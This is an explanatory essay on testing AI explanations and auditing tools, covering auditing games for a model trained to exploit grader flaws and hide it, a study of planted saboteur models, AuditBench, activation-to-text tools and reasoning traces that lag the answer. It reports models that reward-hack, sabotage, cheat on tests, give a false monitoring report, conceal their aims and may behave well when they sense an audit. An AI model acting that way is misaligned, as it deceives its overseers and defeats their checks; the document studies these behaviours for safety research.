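The sound models in step 2 are necessary because an auditor who reports a fault in every model will find every planted fault. Suppose a hospital trains 20 copies of its sepsis model, and ten of them learn to rely on the time of the blood test. Auditors examine the copies with or without feature attributions, with these invented results:

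| | Without attributions | With attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty copies reported as faulty | 40% | 70% |
| Sound copies reported as faulty | 10% | 50% |

If only one in 20 models in real use had such a fault, 17% of the alarms raised without attributions would be correct, compared with 7% of those raised with them, even though attributions look very helpful from the first row alone. Developers who had to investigate every alarm might soon start ignoring the alarms.

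### Faults that nobody suspects

In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions help people recognise defective image classifiers. Some faults were visible in the attributions. For example, heatmaps could reveal that a model had learned to recognise the background instead of the object. But when people had to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were good enough to recommend, they failed to identify the defective ones from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

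In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations help users who don't know which fault to look for. They planted artefacts in training images so that models learned to rely on them, then tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation. The explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown artefacts, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can mark the background as important but can't easily show that the blur mattered. The attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact in models that did not rely on it, which could cause false alarms.

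People who know which fault to look for have an easier task. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, asked six people to judge whether language models relied on racial bias when classifying online comments as toxic or not. The 48 comments all mentioned race, and the models had classified them all correctly. For each comment, participants saw three explanations that scored the words by their influence on the output. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for interpretability, and also rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias.

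To measure the actual bias, the researchers replaced the words for one racial group with words for another and recorded how much the model's predicted probability changed. The last column of the table shows how well participants' bias ratings correlated with this measure. "Size only" means that the explanation showed how much each word mattered but not whether it made a "toxic" prediction more or less likely.

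| Explanation | Interpretability rating | Correlation with measured bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input × gradient, size only | 3.18 | 0.12 |
| Occlusion, size only | 2.92 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 2.78 | 0.34 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| Input × gradient, with direction | 2.44 | −0.08 |
| Attention | 2.26 | 0.40 |

Participants rated bias much more accurately with attention, which they found the hardest to interpret, than with input × gradient (size only), which they found the easiest. Occlusion deletes each word and records how far the output moves. Its two versions contained the same scores, but only one showed the direction of each move. Participants did slightly better without the direction, and four of the six said that explanations without it were more helpful.

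These differences are uncertain. If each comment counts as one independent observation, the 95% intervals are about 0.17 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.43 and about −0.17 to 0.39 for the correlation of 0.12. Wang and colleagues didn't ask for bias ratings before showing the explanations, so the results can be used to compare the explanations but not to measure how much any of them helped.

### Four teams and one faulty model

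Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a much harder search. The company trained a version of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to write whatever it predicted an automatic grader would score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. This objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what.

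After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave each team one of the model's habits and asked what had caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to identify that the model was exploiting flaws in the grader and list all 52 flaws it had learned about. The three teams with access to the model's training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access, failed. On the best team, one researcher working alone took 90 minutes to find the documents that described the grader's flaws, which were a very small part of the training data.

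That team used a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the internal features that became active until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence worked just as well, so the result isn't strong evidence that internal explanations help auditors. The sentence and the documents were both about unintended AI behaviour, so the auditor could connect them without looking inside the model.

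The features were more useful than text search when the starting point was a recipe. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about the grader's flaws. Switching those features on and off also showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. An auditing trial should include a group with a simple search tool. Otherwise, researchers may credit an explanation with a discovery that auditors could have made without it. Anthropic concluded that its work did not establish whether interpretability tools help in practice.

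Four teams are also too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. The result is also weak statistical evidence that access to the training data made the difference. If access had no effect and one team was going to fail anyway, the chance that it would be the team without the data was one in four. The teams' accounts are better evidence, because they describe getting the full list of flaws, or learning what to ask the model about, from documents in the training data. But Anthropic points out that there may be no small set of documents that explains a fault in a real model. The exercise also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it can't show how often the teams would have wrongly reported one.

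### One auditor and five models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise at the company. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones for comparison. The saboteurs did not learn to hide their behaviour from auditors. An automated auditing agent called Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations, using the same settings as in the company's real audits. Samuel Bowman, who does the equivalent job in those audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

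He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. One harmless model had worried him by giving a clearly false report when its task was to monitor another system, but he found no further clear sabotage by it. A bound of 50% is far too high to show that a model is harmless, and in a real audit the team would have followed up on these warning signs.

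Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually described the sabotage correctly in its summaries of single conversations, but it left these cases out of its overall report on the other two saboteurs, whose average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models. The human auditor, Bowman, contributed most by reading the original conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, where he found the evidence that the report had left out. Many of these conversations were listed under "unprompted bizarre behaviour", a broader category than sabotage.

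The harmless models were hard to tell from the saboteurs because their extra training had made them behave worse than the company's public models. If they had behaved as well as the public models, anyone could have picked out the saboteurs from their average scores alone. Researchers should therefore train the harmless models in much the same way as the faulty ones. Otherwise, auditors may detect the side effects of the training instead of the planted fault.

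Someone who flipped a coin for each model would classify all five correctly once in 32 attempts. Bowman also found explicit examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs, which makes his result more convincing. But it's hard to generalise from one experienced auditor. Catching three faulty models out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and clearing two sound ones out of two is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The study shows what Bowman added to the agent's work, but nobody repeated the audit without the agent, so we can't tell how much the agent helped him.

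More realistic saboteurs would also be harder to catch. Treutlein and colleagues expect that if a model's sabotage looked like honest mistakes, auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, because no single conversation would reveal the sabotage. They hadn't seen their automated agents make such comparisons well. A model might also behave well whenever it recognised an audit. Some of the evidence in this exercise came from reasoning text in which a saboteur stated its goal, but a model trained to conceal its aims might not write them down.

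### AuditBench and its automated investigators

People who have taken part in an auditing exercise know the answer, so they can't repeat it with a different tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale by replacing the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, which ranged from constant flattery to a subtle political loyalty. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

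The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it also had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the investigation counted as successful if another language model judged any of them to be right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs. The table shows the success rate across all 56 models for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
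| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

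The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways, and none of them explains the model's internal activity. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. It accounted for almost all of the tools' advantage over chat, since the same tools did no better than chat without it.

Five tools that inspect or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but could be very useful in particular cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, because the auditor could get ideas for questions from features related to AI governance.

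Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on each model, and a language model judged whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigation. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes:

- Investigators didn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, they never tried it.
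- Tools drew them away from better methods. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Altering the model to be more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have.
- They had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its growing enthusiasm as conversations went on, and investigators mistook this for flattery.

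In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats used in programming competitions, but the investigators went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. A panel of experts who were shown that feature and told about the fault would probably have called the feature a good explanation. An explanation can be accurate and relevant without helping someone who doesn't already know the answer, so developers need to test it in a complete investigation.

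These results are about Claude Haiku 4.5 and can't establish how human auditors would perform. A person might try an unfamiliar tool more often, or recognise what rising enthusiasm meant, but might also tire after reading 50 summaries. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The scoring is also more generous than a real audit, where someone who made ten allegations about a model, nine of them false, would seem like a poor auditor. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the nine other guesses aren't penalised if one is right, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

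### Explanations written for auditors

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, translate a model's activations into sentences for the auditor, whereas researchers have to name a sparse autoencoder's features themselves. One part, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description.

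The developers score the result by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals:

reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After the first stage of training, on summaries of ordinary text, the tools scored about 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

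The score measures how much information the reconstructor gets from the description, so it doesn't test human readers. In early experiments that skipped the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Even with the summaries, the writing got worse as training continued. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. An auditor could still misunderstand a description or believe a false one.

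Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text Claude had been reading. They report false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records identified the subject correctly but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

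The researchers also deleted claims from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for auditors to check individual claims this way. Claude has a separate activation for each word or piece of a word, and a claim's recurrence in the descriptions of several neighbouring activations was a better sign that it was true.

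From this experience, they recommend that people:

- read the descriptions for their themes and don't rely on individual details;
- give more weight to a claim that recurs across several words;
- check claims about the text against the text itself;
- treat an account of the model's reasoning as a hypothesis and test it with another method.

They applied these rules to a test in which they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that instead of the calculator. They also referred to deception, which could have alarmed an auditor. But these references appeared only at the word where Claude gave its answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than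 planned to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network confirmed that Claude had computed 491 in advance, but didn't settle whether the researchers were right about the deception.

The main weakness of the rules is that the researchers derived the ones about themes and repetition from claims about the text. The same patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to auditors. If a tool consistently misdescribed some kind of reasoning, the false claim would recur across many words, and the second rule would make the auditor more confident in it.

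The descriptions have helped researchers find at least one real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the text gave any reason to think so. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and there they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. A few successful cases can't show how often the descriptions mislead auditors.

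For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the four-team exercise, again using a language model as the auditor, this time Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the descriptions, the auditor could identify the hidden objective without any access to the training data, which the human team without the data had failed to do. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions didn't help when the auditor could search only the early training data. It found the documents about the grader's flaws there almost immediately, and the descriptions were more of a distraction. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

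A human auditor would also struggle with the amount of text. Each description is about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the descriptions of a conversation can be hundreds of times longer than the conversation itself. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every activation in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to examine, and may miss a fault in the ones they skip. When the researchers sampled 50 activations per conversation in the blackmail test, Claude's suspicion of being tested showed up less often in the descriptions than in its own written reasoning.

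A trial with human auditors could measure both problems. Researchers would plant faults in only some of the models, then give one group of auditors the real descriptions and another group descriptions taken from unrelated activations. They could also insert false claims about the model's reasoning into some of the real descriptions and count how many auditors repeated them in their reports. Teaching the reading rules to only half of the auditors would show whether the rules help people reject those claims.

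Auditors may soon depend more on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely toward work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

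## Using language models in place of human readers

AuditBench used a language model in place of human auditors. To save money and time, researchers also test explanations on stand-in readers, which are language models used in place of human participants. The invented sepsis trial needs 35 clinicians for each version of the panel, so testing ten versions would take 350 clinicians, while a language model could read all ten in an afternoon. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, suggest using stand-ins for early feedback on designs meant for clinicians, so that busy experts see only the more promising ones. This works only if the stand-in responds to explanations roughly as clinicians would.

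### A prediction test in one prompt

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used prediction tests to compare explanations based on concepts, which are components of a network's internal activity. One of the classifiers they explained sorts short biographies into ten professions. The test has three phases:

1. The stand-in reads a description of the task and a general explanation of the classifier. The explanation gives the five words that most activate each concept, and plus and minus signs show how strongly the concept counts for or against each profession.
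2. It reads 20 biographies with the classifier's output for each. Some versions also show which concepts contributed.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new biographies, without explanations, which could reveal the output.

In one prompt, two concepts counted toward "dentist". The first included the words "dentistry" and "tooth", and the second included "patel", "delhi" and "india". A reader who used the second concept would expect the classifier to lean toward "dentist" for people with links to India, which they couldn't work out from knowing what dentists do.

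Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. They ranked each explanation method by how many others it usually beat under the same conditions. The three language models standing in for human readers produced similar rankings. Two methods came at or near the bottom, mostly below giving no explanation. The main experiment used more than 23,000 prompts and cost about $7.

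Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods in the same order as the language models did. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that people would, because models trained on similar text may share tendencies.

### Solving the task without the explanation

In ConSim, explanations made no clear difference when the prompt showed the real names of the professions or other classes. Poché and another team investigated why in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used four small language models as stand-ins for human readers and added two kinds of explanation, feature attributions and written reasons. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as in ConSim. For three of the models, concept explanations generally raised scores by only one to three percentage points, and the other two kinds raised them less. The fourth model mostly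 scored worse with explanations.

The researchers suspect that the stand-ins were mostly classifying the texts themselves. With only the task description and class names, and no information about the classifier's behaviour, stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets. Half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so

score = 0.5 × share of right outputs matched + 0.5 × share of wrong outputs matched

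A stand-in that scores 70% must therefore match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct output. It can do this without any information about the classifier, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

On one set of film reviews, language models given only the class names identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier's output only about half the time, so they were judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. Telling the models to reproduce that output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

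The content of the explanations also mattered surprisingly little. For a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" mainly by its opposition to words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to an average score of 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

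The explanations may have contained little of use, so these results don't prove that the stand-ins ignored them. The stand-ins also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out any reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

### Explanations that reveal the hidden labels

ConSim tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0". The stand-in must then infer what the labels mean from the examples and explanations, and explanations clearly raise its score. But an explanation that links Class_0 to the word "surgery" reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the stand-in can then go back to classifying the biographies itself.

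To expose this problem, the follow-up study added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which the "explanation" for each class is its real name. This gives the stand-in no information about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real method. On average, it scored 13.8 percentage points above no explanation and 2.2 points above a sparse autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's gain of about 11.6 points over no explanation may reflect real information about the classifier, but the test can't separate that from the effect of the leaked class names. When the prompt already showed the class names, the baseline made almost no difference.

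Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms reveal them too. A sepsis test that renamed "high risk" and "low risk" as A and B would have the same weakness, since a panel that lists a lactate of 4.1 makes it fairly obvious which is which. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends that researchers:

- include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong;
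- add a baseline that only leaks the labels;
- use several stand-ins, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately;
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that stand-ins can't easily solve from what they already know.

Hase and Potts's filter for questions on which the two models disagree would also block the first shortcut.

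### Comparing stand-ins with people

Researchers can check language-model stand-ins more directly by having them repeat a study already done with people. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated an experiment on two kinds of explanation, and their best stand-ins reproduced 6 of its 9 statistical results. All seven models tested did best on predicting outputs and worst on rating their own confidence. The researchers add that this approach can't measure whether clinicians trust a system.

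Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five human studies for 14 models and compared only the order in which people and models ranked the explanations. Stand-ins can get the order right even if their scores are wrong, as long as they misjudge each explanation by a similar amount. The order of explanations A and B is certain to survive if

|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|

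Suppose clinicians catch 50% of a model's mistakes with panel A and 44% with panel B. If a language model standing in for them catches 70% with A and 61% with B, its rates are far too high but still rank the panels correctly. If it caught 74% with B, the ranking would be wrong. Stand-ins are therefore most useful when the difference between panels is large for human readers.

The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. High correlations could easily arise by chance in three of the five studies, because they compared only three conditions. With three conditions, three of the six possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a random ranking would reach 0.5 half the time.

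The least certain result came from the study with experts, in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. The average correlation was 0.57, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.64, and two of the 14 stand-ins had a correlation of −0.5. Kenny and colleagues left a text-classification task out of their main results because the models did so well on it without help, so those results cover only tasks where an explanation had room to improve the stand-ins' performance.

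Language models that stand in for human readers are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect. In an experiment on political headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

### Accepting wrong answers

Language models that stand in for human readers and judge whether an answer is right can be misled by its explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation for the answer. The table shows the average results.

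| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid the large rise in false acceptances. The models' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) did not clearly change, but their threshold for accepting an answer dropped. Vague text that only sounded like an explanation made them slightly less willing to accept answers, so the shift seems to come from specific support for the answer. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain justifications.

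The invented sepsis panel affected clinicians in much the same way, but that doesn't mean language models can be used to measure the effect on people. Cai and colleagues had people rate the quality of the questions and explanations but didn't have them judge the answers under the same conditions. The size of the effect also depended on the model and the prompt. When told to be conservative about accepting persuasively explained answers, one model rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while another rejected 1 point fewer. Because one sentence in the prompt can change the false-acceptance rate this much, the rate is a poor estimate of how often clinicians would accept a wrong rating.

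### Forecasting workload

In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can forecast people's NASA-TLX ratings. They recruited 162 people online to write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of the task, a more complex one and a badly presented one. The forecasts were closest to the human ratings when the researchers told the model to imagine being a person and had it carry out the task first. The correlation between forecasts and human ratings reached 0.834 on the chatbot task and was lower on the other two.

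The calculation pooled all six scales, so part of the correlation may come from knowing that computer work is mentally but not physically demanding. The average workload scores, from 0 to 100, give a clearer picture:

| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Model | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
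| Website | Model | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Model | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The model correctly predicted that both harder versions would increase the workload. But it predicted that the complex website would be more demanding than the badly presented one, and people found the reverse. Its comments did not mention that item names appeared only when the user pointed at them. Kuo and colleagues suggest rescaling the model's ratings to match people's, which would correct their overall level but not their order. A hospital using such ratings to choose between a cluttered panel and a longer one could therefore choose wrongly. None of the tasks involved reading an explanation of a model's output, and the participants were laypeople, so the study is only indirect evidence about clinicians reading a panel.

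### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers who replace people with language models to justify the replacement and report how well the models agree with people and with each other. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two readers who accept almost everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

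κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a clinician and a stand-in each judge the same 100 sepsis ratings, with these invented results:

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-in accepts | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Stand-in rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The stand-in and the clinician agree on 78 of the 100 ratings. If their judgements were unrelated, they would still agree on (0.90 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 74% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.15. The stand-in rejected only 4 of the 20 ratings that the clinician rejected, so it would be a poor guide to what clinicians catch.

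Model and human predictions matched roughly 60% of the time in Hong and Roth's study. By the same formula, that would give a kappa of only 0.2 if both answered "yes" half the time. Models and students agreed more closely with each other in Zhu and colleagues' study, with a kappa of about 0.5.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one response is much more common than the other. Cai and colleagues therefore used an alternative, Gwet's AC1, to measure agreement between their human raters. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.70. The two measures define chance agreement differently, so researchers should choose one in advance and publish the full table. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 ratings, its approximate 95% interval here is −0.16 to 0.47.

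### Validating a stand-in

The hospital could validate a stand-in for the sepsis panel as follows:

1. Recruit a small group of the nurses and physicians who will see the alerts. Have them judge a sample of ratings that includes many errors, some with the panel and some without it.
2. Give several language models the same cases and instructions. Include a scrambled panel to check that the content of the real one affects their judgements.
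3. Calculate kappa between each model and each clinician, separately for right and wrong ratings. Compare it with kappa between pairs of clinicians.
4. Check whether the models and clinicians make the same errors.
5. Check whether the panel changes the models' judgements in the same direction as the clinicians' judgements.

The comparison between clinicians in step 3 shows how much agreement is realistic. Physicians diagnosing sepsis from written cases had a kappa of only 0.29 with each other, so a language model with a similar kappa against physicians might be doing as well as another physician.

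Step 4 is necessary because equally accurate readers can make different errors. Suppose a clinician and a stand-in each misjudge 30 of 100 ratings. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about 9, and the stand-in can't help the hospital find the ratings that mislead clinicians. The stand-in can help if they share 24. The hospital can measure this overlap by calculating kappa on whether each judgement was right or wrong, which gives 0 for 9 shared errors and 0.71 for 24.

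If a stand-in passes these checks, the result applies only to this panel and these readers. The hospital would need to repeat the checks if it switched to a different language model or a very different kind of explanation.

### When to use a stand-in

The evidence supports using stand-ins to screen designs before a human study. The hospital could compare ten panels with a stand-in, drop those that do clearly worse, and test the best two or three on clinicians. It should keep designs with similar scores, because stand-ins are least reliable when differences are small. Running the stand-in more times makes its ranking more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the clinicians' ranking.

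A language model can also reveal faults in the test. If it answers most of the comprehension questions correctly without seeing the panel, clinicians may be able to do so too, and the hospital can replace those questions before recruiting anyone.

Only a study of the experts themselves can establish whether they understand an explanation, how much it adds to their workload, and how often they will accept a wrong answer. In the studies above, language models' ratings of confidence and workload differed from people's, and the closest test of expert readers gave an uncertain result.

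But when the explanations are meant for a language model, as they would be if a developer used AuditBench's investigators for real audits, testing that model tests the actual reader. The developer would have to repeat the test for a newer model, though.

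## Where human judgement fails as a check

A clearer panel or more training for readers would prevent many of the mistakes they made in these tests. But even an ideal reader can't find information that an explanation doesn't contain, or read more explanations than they have time for. Developers have also usually trained the model for some purpose other than writing text that people can check. In these situations, adding readers helps little, and people have to check the model in other ways.

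### Two models, one explanation

Suppose a hospital has two sepsis models. Model A relies on lactate and blood pressure, while model B relies on the time of the blood test. For one patient, both produce the same explanation: "High risk, because her lactate is 4.1 and her blood pressure is low." The hospital picks one model at random, shows a nurse its explanation, and asks whether it is faithful.

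It is faithful if model A wrote it and unfaithful if model B did. But the nurse sees the same words either way, so she has the same probability, q, of answering "faithful" in both cases. Her expected accuracy is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

for any value of q. A professor of intensive care with a whole day to think about it would also score 50%, and so would a committee of professors. If the hospital knew that nine in ten of its models were like A, a reader could score 90% by always answering "faithful", but that knowledge wouldn't come from the sentence.

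Different processes usually produce somewhat different explanations. If A and B produced identical text for 90% of patients, and the nurse guessed on those but could always tell A and B apart on the other 10%, she would score (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 55%.

Readers have no record of the model's internal process to compare an explanation with. They can still catch some false explanations, such as a translation of Claude's activations that misdescribes the text Claude was reading.

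The best response is to change something and run the model again. An auditor can change the time of the blood test from 3 a.m. to noon and leave the rest of the record alone. Only model B's rating will fall. In the deletion experiment by Levy and colleagues, the researchers could find the influential sentence by deleting sentences, but people who only read the reasoning found it 29% of the time, barely better than guessing.

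Interventions have weaknesses too. The auditor has to think of changing the time of the blood test, and nothing in the explanation suggests doing so. An edited record may describe a patient who could never exist, and the model may behave oddly on it. If a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, and either is enough for a high rating, changing only one will have no effect, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

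### When reasoning text lags behind the answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has already settled on its answer while its reasoning text still seems to be working toward one. After each step of the text, they estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, using the logit lens, a method that converts a network's internal activity into probabilities for words. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30%, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

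Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, 58% of those detected, the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like reasoning.

The 61.9% figure is hard to interpret by itself. If a model solves an easy sum at once and then writes out the working, it would count as mismatched until it stated the total, even if the working is sound. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model that settles early on a wrong one. Agreement ranged from 4% for one model on planning problems to 91% for another on logic problems.

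The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers replaced the text of steps that showed only this kind of mismatch, final-answer accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In a second test, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at a mismatch-only step than at a random one. This comparison is less convincing because steps written after the model has settled on an answer probably come later on average, so cutting there leaves more of the reasoning in place.

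A reader would have trouble recognising these steps. Li and colleagues gave three language models only the text, and the models labelled 82% of the cases as a different kind of mismatch, in which a model settles on its answer well before stating it. The three mostly agreed with each other, so agreement among readers was again a poor sign of accuracy. Some of the confusion may come from the labels, since most of the mismatched steps fitted more than one. Nobody has yet run the same test on people.

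The model's written explanation can still help a physician check the answer, but an auditor who wants to know what made the model choose that answer needs to remove or replace the explanation and see what changes.

### Text that trains models well but reads badly

Developers often use the reasoning text of one model to train another. They want text that makes the second model more accurate, which may not be text that people can follow.

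Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a person's life happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of training text: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of that reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it, and short, correct steps generated by a program. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's original reasoning.

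They then recruited 100 people online and showed each five examples of one kind of text. The table gives some of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | R1's original text | Summaries | Explanations | Program-written steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
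| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People gave their worst ratings to the text that trained models best, and their best ratings for clarity to the program-written steps, which improved the models least. The reporting is a little careless. The paper calls these figures medians, though 3.46 is almost certainly an average, and in one place it gives the number of participants as 125. The bigger weakness is that participants only rated the text and never answered questions with right answers, so the study shows that they found R1's text hard work to read, but not how badly they misunderstood it.

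A longer paper by the same researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), appears to report ratings from the same 100 people, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The researchers also trained small models on reasoning that cited the wrong facts but ended in the right answer, and this did not always reduce accuracy. In one example, the question was where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The model correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, but its reasoning cited a job at an air force college in 1959, so someone who judged the answer by the reasoning would have rejected it.

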